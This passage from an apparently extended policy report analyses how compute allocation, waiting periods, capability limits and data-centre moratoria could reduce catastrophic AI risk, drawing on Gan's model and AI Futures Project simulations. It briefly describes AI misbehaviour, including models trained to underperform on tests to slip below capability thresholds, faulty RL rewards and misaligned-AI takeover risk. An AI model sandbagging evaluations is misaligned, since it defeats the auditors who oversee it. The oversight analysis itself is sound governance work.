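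If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers and safety's share is the same throughout, this budget raises that share from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute. Customers keep 35.2 per cent, and no capability arrives late. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

Spending the same safety budget early reduces the risk more. If the company gives safety 25.8 per cent of its compute until about month 12 and 5 per cent afterwards, the risk falls to 52.1 per cent. If it can change the share at 12 points, it starts with more than a third of its compute in safety, returns to 5 per cent at about month 15, and reduces the risk to 51.0 per cent. Knowledge gained early protects against almost all the danger in the period. Customers also lose less when compute goes to safety early, because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

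Taking chips from capability research instead delays the final milestone by about 0.11 months per percentage point, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research no longer needs after the final milestone. How much the wait for chips matters depends on how many of them customers can use.

The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point of compute, starting from the customer-funded allocation above. Service losses are in Gan's own units, and the whole 11.5 per cent budget contains 3.61 of them.

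| Who gives up one percentage point | Cut in total hazard | Services lost | Hazard cut per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 per cent of the company's compute after the period ends. If they can use more, they would lose a lot from a delay, so taking the chips from them now does less harm. If they can use less, capability research should contribute too. For example, if customers can use only 45 per cent, the best constant rule cuts research to 40.7 per cent and reduces the risk to 54.8 per cent. When the company can use the safety compute early, also cutting research adds less than one percentage point.

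The answer changes if capability research starts with a share of 65 per cent instead of 50. Removing one percentage point then slows research by about 0.09 months instead of 0.11, because it is a smaller fraction of research's share. The threshold rises to 97.4 per cent. Customers can never have that much, because safety keeps at least 5 per cent, so taking chips from capability research sacrifices less however many freed chips customers can use. In Gan's baseline, this holds once research's share exceeds 64 per cent.

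Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in early 2026 apparently did not go to serving paying customers. But that figure includes more than capability research, whose own share could be below 64 per cent, the point at which Gan's conclusion changes.

Two other choices also shift the burden towards capability research. If society accepts a larger loss of services, customers have fewer chips left and value each further one more. Above a budget of about 30 per cent, taking chips from research loses less value than taking them from customers, even if customers can use every freed chip. The burden also shifts towards research if the value of extra services falls off faster than the square root assumes. With a fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 per cent. Gan cites estimates of how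 demand for AI text responds to price that would imply even faster diminishing returns, but they cover only the short run.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 5 per cent share for safety is an assumption, although Anthropic's one-week estimate is close to it. A company that already gave safety 18 per cent would gain less from each extra chip given to safety, and Gan's threshold would rise to 91 per cent, which would favour slowing capability research.

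The 75 per cent risk is a judgment that the AI Futures Project offered as an example. Gan notes that Samotsvety Forecasting gave 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The customer-funded rule with early spending reduces a 25 per cent risk to 13.8 per cent, and a 5 per cent risk to 2.6 per cent. The choice between customers and research stays the same because all the hazards shrink in proportion, so someone who rejects the 75 per cent figure can still use that part of the analysis, but the absolute benefit is much smaller when the starting risk is this low.

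The assumed productivity of safety research affects the result more and is harder to justify. Gan derives it from another AI Futures Project judgment, that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. If the judgment had been 30 per cent instead of 40, the 51.0 per cent result would have been about 43 per cent. If it had been 50, the result would have been about 58. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

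Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final milestone, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe in one of Gan's scenarios exceeds 99 per cent, even with the extra safety compute. A policy that looks good over 18 months could therefore achieve very little if it only postpones the danger.

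The results also depend on whether safety research advances capability. If it never does, a regulator can choose constant shares before knowing how productive safety research is, and the resulting risk at the baseline budget is within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice among the rules Gan compares. If safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points even when customers can use all the freed chips. Better models then arrive sooner, so customers lose less than expected under the regulator's rule, and a better-informed regulator would have used the difference for more safety. For this decision, learning how much safety work advances capability would be more useful than learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive.

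Finally, the model includes only one company, which always complies with the regulator. It represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on how late any capability may arrive. The results describe what a regulator could achieve with full control over a company's chips, which no regulator has now.

### The AI Futures Project's simulations

The AI Futures Project also simulated a restriction on capability research. In its main case, the restriction starts when AI can do all software engineering. From then on, 70 per cent of a company's compute serves outside customers, 25 per cent goes to published safety research and 5 per cent goes to capability research. The project assumes that the safety research helps capability as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on capability research would.

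Gan's equations give a rough estimate of the delay. With an effective research share of 10 per cent, the 18-month period would last about 28 months, a delay of about 10 months. With 5 per cent and no help from safety work, it would last about 33 months, a delay of about 15. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so only the first delay would fit, narrowly, within the American lead. Gan finds that a research share of 7.7 per cent, with 25 per cent for safety, would cause a delay of exactly 12 months.

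In the simulations, most of the extra time under fixed shares comes at relatively low levels of capability. If companies are instead limited to models at least nine months old for their research, progress is faster than under fixed shares at low levels and slower at high ones. Starting any restriction before AI can do all software engineering mostly delays that milestone and adds less time to the more dangerous period after it.

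These results depend on a forecasting model that has weaknesses. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an earlier version, put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's extreme sensitivity to METR's own time horizons. Changing one parameter, which controls whether the growth of time horizons speeds up, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That criticism mostly concerns when the dangerous period starts, and casts less doubt on how a restriction would divide the extra time within it.

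The AI Futures Project considers time more valuable late in AI development. Models are more dangerous then, so going too fast does more harm, and they are also better at helping with alignment. Gan finds that early pauses are more valuable, but under different assumptions. In Gan's baseline, safety research is equally productive throughout, and everything learned about weak models still applies to strong ones.

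Gan tests what happens without those assumptions, using a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the chips used for capability research. In the baseline, the best time to pause is immediately, which cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Pausing immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end, the best time moves to month 2. With both changes, it moves to month 9, and pausing then cuts the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately.

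The three-point difference is small compared with the benefit of pausing at either time. The AI Futures Project also points out that waiting is risky, because a government that plans to act later may change its mind, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it is time to act.

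## Rules that would act on compute or data centres

None of the rules in these simulations is law. California and New York use compute only to decide which developers their AI laws cover, and the states and towns that have blocked new data centres did so mainly to keep electricity bills down and protect the grid and water supplies. More ambitious proposals would control how a company divides its chips or how soon it can use a new model. A company could cheat on almost any of them if nobody outside it could see what its chips were doing.

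### Compute thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A training run using the whole Abilene site would pass that threshold in two to four days at the speeds estimated earlier. Grok 4 used about five times the threshold, and Llama 3 405B used less than half of it.

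A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a general safety framework, summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks from the model, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

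New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Neither law sets a minimum testing period or reserves compute for safety. A company could test a model for three days, publish an honest report and release the model in California the same afternoon, if its own framework allowed it. The laws do make hurried testing easier to notice. They also focus on public release, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that even storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft.

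Compute thresholds also have loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get a capable model with less training compute counted toward the threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, training a new model on an older one's outputs, enlarging an already trained model, and using more compute when the model runs. SB 53 closes part of the first loophole by counting fine-tuning. The others matter little for the leading companies, whose models are well over the threshold, but they could let a smaller developer build a dangerous model without being covered by the law.

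### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project proposes to regulate the use of compute directly. The law would set minimums at the shares used in its simulations, 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. A 100 per cent minimum for customers would amount to a pause, because any chip that customers didn't need would have to stand idle.

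These shares are far from current practice. By the earlier estimates, serving paying customers took 27 to 41 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and safety work took about 4 per cent. A quarter of the company's compute would have cost $1.4 billion in the second quarter, enough for nine of the $150 million tests that could rule out a one-in-a-million failure. Safety researchers probably couldn't use that much compute well today, though they might be able to if AI ran most of the experiments.

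A company could evade the customer minimum by having a friendly firm pay for the model's answers, filter them and sell them back as training data. The company could also train on its logs of real customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

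The safety minimum is harder to enforce because some research serves both safety and capabilities, and the company understands that research far better than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes making the company publish the code and results of the research done with this compute. A company that used the compute for capability research would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was public, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

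Publication could make safety research less useful, though. A company wouldn't want to publish experiments run on its newest algorithms and production code, so its researchers might study models that differ from the ones it uses. That would waste their main advantage over outsiders, access to frontier models. Publishing hacking or biology tests in full could also help attackers.

The proposal would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would rise to 25 per cent only if the arrangement produced mostly safety progress. A company could also meet it by donating compute to safety non-profits, which would help researchers who now work with four GPUs.

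The rule is less clear about routine testing. If a company can't publish an evaluation of an unreleased model and has no exemption for it, the evaluation would presumably count towards the same 5 per cent as capability research. That would give managers a new reason to keep tests short. A workable rule would need to exempt pre-release tests and safeguards, and auditors would have to check that companies didn't disguise training as testing.

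The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to replace compute shares with a limit on each company's risk, such as 1 per cent a month, as estimated by independent assessors. A company could then lower its estimated risk by withdrawing a misaligned model, which makes no difference under a compute-share rule. But assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but they apply equally to every company.

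### Checking how companies use their chips

Dean and Larsen propose that people and AI systems sort a company's logged jobs into capability research and everything else, and that the company publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example of an unrestricted company, 66 per cent of compute goes to capability research, including customer conversations that the company later trains on. Other customer service takes 19 per cent, safeguard classifiers 4 per cent and other research 4 per cent, while 7 per cent of the chips are idle. In a restricted version, capability research falls to 20 per cent and customer service rises to 51 per cent.

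Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company does not label as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent, but a new sample every two weeks would make the mislabelling hard to hide for long. This works only if readers can recognise capability research from a description.

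Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. They expect executives who face those penalties to check their own staff more carefully.

A sample can't reveal chips missing from the log. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes such hidden compute as a weakness of nearly every plan to slow AI development, including plans that never mention compute. A ban on using a new model for research, for example, is hard to enforce if the company can run the model on chips the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore need a full inventory of chips as well as a record of their use. Satellite images and power records could help find a large hidden site, but they wouldn't reveal a few thousand chips rented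 through another firm.

Lifland also argues that delaying training runs isn't enough. If researchers keep improving their software during the delay, the improvements accumulate, and the next run may bring a sudden jump in ability. A rival could steal the unused improvements. This accumulation is the software version of the chip overhang, and a cap on research compute would reduce it.

Within one country, auditors with legal backing could probably enforce such rules using ordinary records. An international agreement would be harder to check, because a government might help its companies cheat. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. The shutdown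 would also stop safety research that needs their chips.

### Waiting periods before internal use

When Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run in November 2026, it also promised to wait 14 days after it finishes training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research meant to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

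Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law covering the whole industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of commercial pressure. It may be, but a company has good reason to accept a longer wait only if its rivals have to wait too. The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal legislation. Another would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.

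Anna Wang (2026) proposes a stricter wait in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. For the next 10 days, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might later rise to 90 days. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes limiting companies' internal research to publicly released models.

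| Proposal | Wait | What the company can't use the model for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own commitment | 14 days | Research to improve later models |
| Amodei, for a federal law | 60–90 days | Research to improve later models |
| Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Anything except safety testing |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months | AI research, perhaps with exceptions for safety |
| Brinton | Until public release | AI research |

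Anthropic's wait of 14 days, or ten business days, is short for thorough testing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and worked actively on it for three. A 60-day wait would allow that much work and some time to investigate surprising results.

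However, Anthropic's promise only limits what the new model can do. Staff can use the model for safety research from the first day, but they don't have to finish any tests by the fourteenth day. Wang's version gives testers a period in which nobody else inside the company can rely on the model. Other teams can continue with older models during the wait, so the company doesn't need to leave chips idle and loses only the extra speed the new model would have brought.

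That extra speed and the delay may both be modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates a 60-day wait and finds that it delays superintelligence by only about four months, because research continues with a model that is only slightly weaker. A waiting period is therefore more useful for giving testers time than for slowing the field.

The rule's details also affect how easy it is to evade. If a rule covers only models that "advance the frontier", a company could take many small steps and claim that none counts. Wang would compare each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps would add up and eventually trigger a new wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Auditors would still have to check that researchers weren't using the restricted model through its public version,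 or using a rival's new model instead.

Wang would let developers keep training a model during the wait. If the wait also delayed the next stage of training, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. One drawback of the fingerprint is that a late correction produces new weights and restarts the wait, which could discourage developers from fixing small faults. Wang makes an exception for emergencies, such as when a company needs a corrected model to counter one that is already doing damage.

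The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would limit AI's role in AI research much more. Under it, Anthropic's researchers in August 2026 could have used only models that finished training by about November 2025. Almost all the growth in Claude's share of the company's research came after February, when staff already had models newer than those. Part of that growth came from better tools and habits, but the rule would probably have prevented most of it.

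Safety researchers would lose the same help unless they were exempt. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. Losing the exceptions would seriously set back the automated safety research that several of the more optimistic forecasts depend on. To keep the exception for safety research, the project suggests allowing that research only within the published share of compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge a cap on research compute about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later.

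Both the nine-month rule and Brinton's would let the public see a model before its developer used it to help build the next one. Rules that delay only public release do the opposite. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against them unless development and internal use also slow down, because a company could keep improving its models while everyone else knew less about them.

### Limits on how capable a model can be

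On the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

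Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50 per cent has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would have to use a common unit such as the character.

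Pre-training directly reduces perplexity, so an auditor could test a checkpoint halfway through a run to see how close it was to the limit. The test needs text the model hasn't seen, but no tools, sandbox or long runs, and it would cost very little compared with a hacking evaluation. Testers could also use the result to tell when they will soon need more compute and time.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could game it by fine-tuning the tested copy to spread its probabilities too evenly, which would raise its perplexity without removing its underlying capabilities.

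The last objection is the most serious for safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Anthropic also found faulty tasks and rewards in this stage in 2026. A strict limit on perplexity could therefore shift work out of the stage that is easiest to measure and into one that has caused many of the known problems.

The AI Futures Project instead suggests a broad index of benchmark results, some of them private. Companies could game that too, by training a model to do badly on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could uncover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. The index would be a closer measure of danger, but it would cost much more. The AISI experiments suggest that a low token limit during testing could make a model score below a threshold it should have crossed, so the rule would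 have to specify how much compute testers get.

### Data-centre moratoria

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose a statewide moratorium on large new data centres. In June the legislature had passed a bill for a one-year halt, as French (2026) reports in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, but Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the moratorium by executive order, for up to a year. It halts projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state.

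Maine nearly became the first state to temporarily ban data centres above 20 megawatts. Its legislature approved the ban, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a developer had asked for local letters of support to make the veto easier to defend. State senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted the ban, which would run until 1 November 2027 (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). It could take effect immediately with two-thirds support in both chambers, and the state will have a new governor.

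Local bans are more common. Wells, Wiscasset and six other Maine towns adopted restrictions in November. Dover-Foxcroft considered a six-month ban even though a data centre there was unlikely (O'Connor 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). By July, lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict construction. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, but Congress has not passed one.

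AI safety is not among the main reasons for the state measures. New York is studying effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Supporters in Maine mention electricity bills, water, land and jobs. Sanders came closer to a safety argument when he said a moratorium would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. None of the state measures would let a developer build sooner in return for promising better security or more safety research.

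The state bans probably give safety researchers very little extra time. None of the five largest sites is in New York or Maine, and a developer can build in another state. It could also build several sites just under the limit and link them. A 50-megawatt site with modern Nvidia chips holds roughly 43,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, so 30 to 35 such sites would match Colossus 2. A single 50-megawatt site would hold about as much compute as Anthropic's safety work appears to use.

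A national ban would have a larger but slower effect. American data centres typically take two years from approval to first operation, so a ban on new approvals in early 2027 would mostly reduce capacity from 2029. Owners could meanwhile put newer chips into existing buildings. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts of 2027 to 2030 for fully automated software engineering, so the ban might reduce capacity only after the period they most want to slow down. To slow research sooner, the government would have to stop projects already under way or restrict the use of existing chips.

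Some of the lost construction would move abroad, though not all of it could move quickly. Developers can build about as fast in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, but much more slowly in Britain or Germany. Moving could also make safety worse if the new sites were harder to protect from foreign intelligence agencies. The existing bans are too recent and too local to show how much construction would leave the country. Most likely, they will push it into neighbouring states.

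Whether a shortage would hurt safety research first depends on the company. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly did not get the chips it was promised in 2023 and 2024, but the same company moved safety jobs to its secure clusters first in August 2026. A construction limit would not protect safety research's share of compute, and safety teams can point to less revenue than teams that serve customers. In Gan's model, slower growth in compute reduces the risk only slightly, even when safety research keeps its percentage. A government that wanted to limit construction for safety reasons would do better to also set a minimum share of compute for safety research, so that managers couldn't make up the shortage by cutting the smallest budget.
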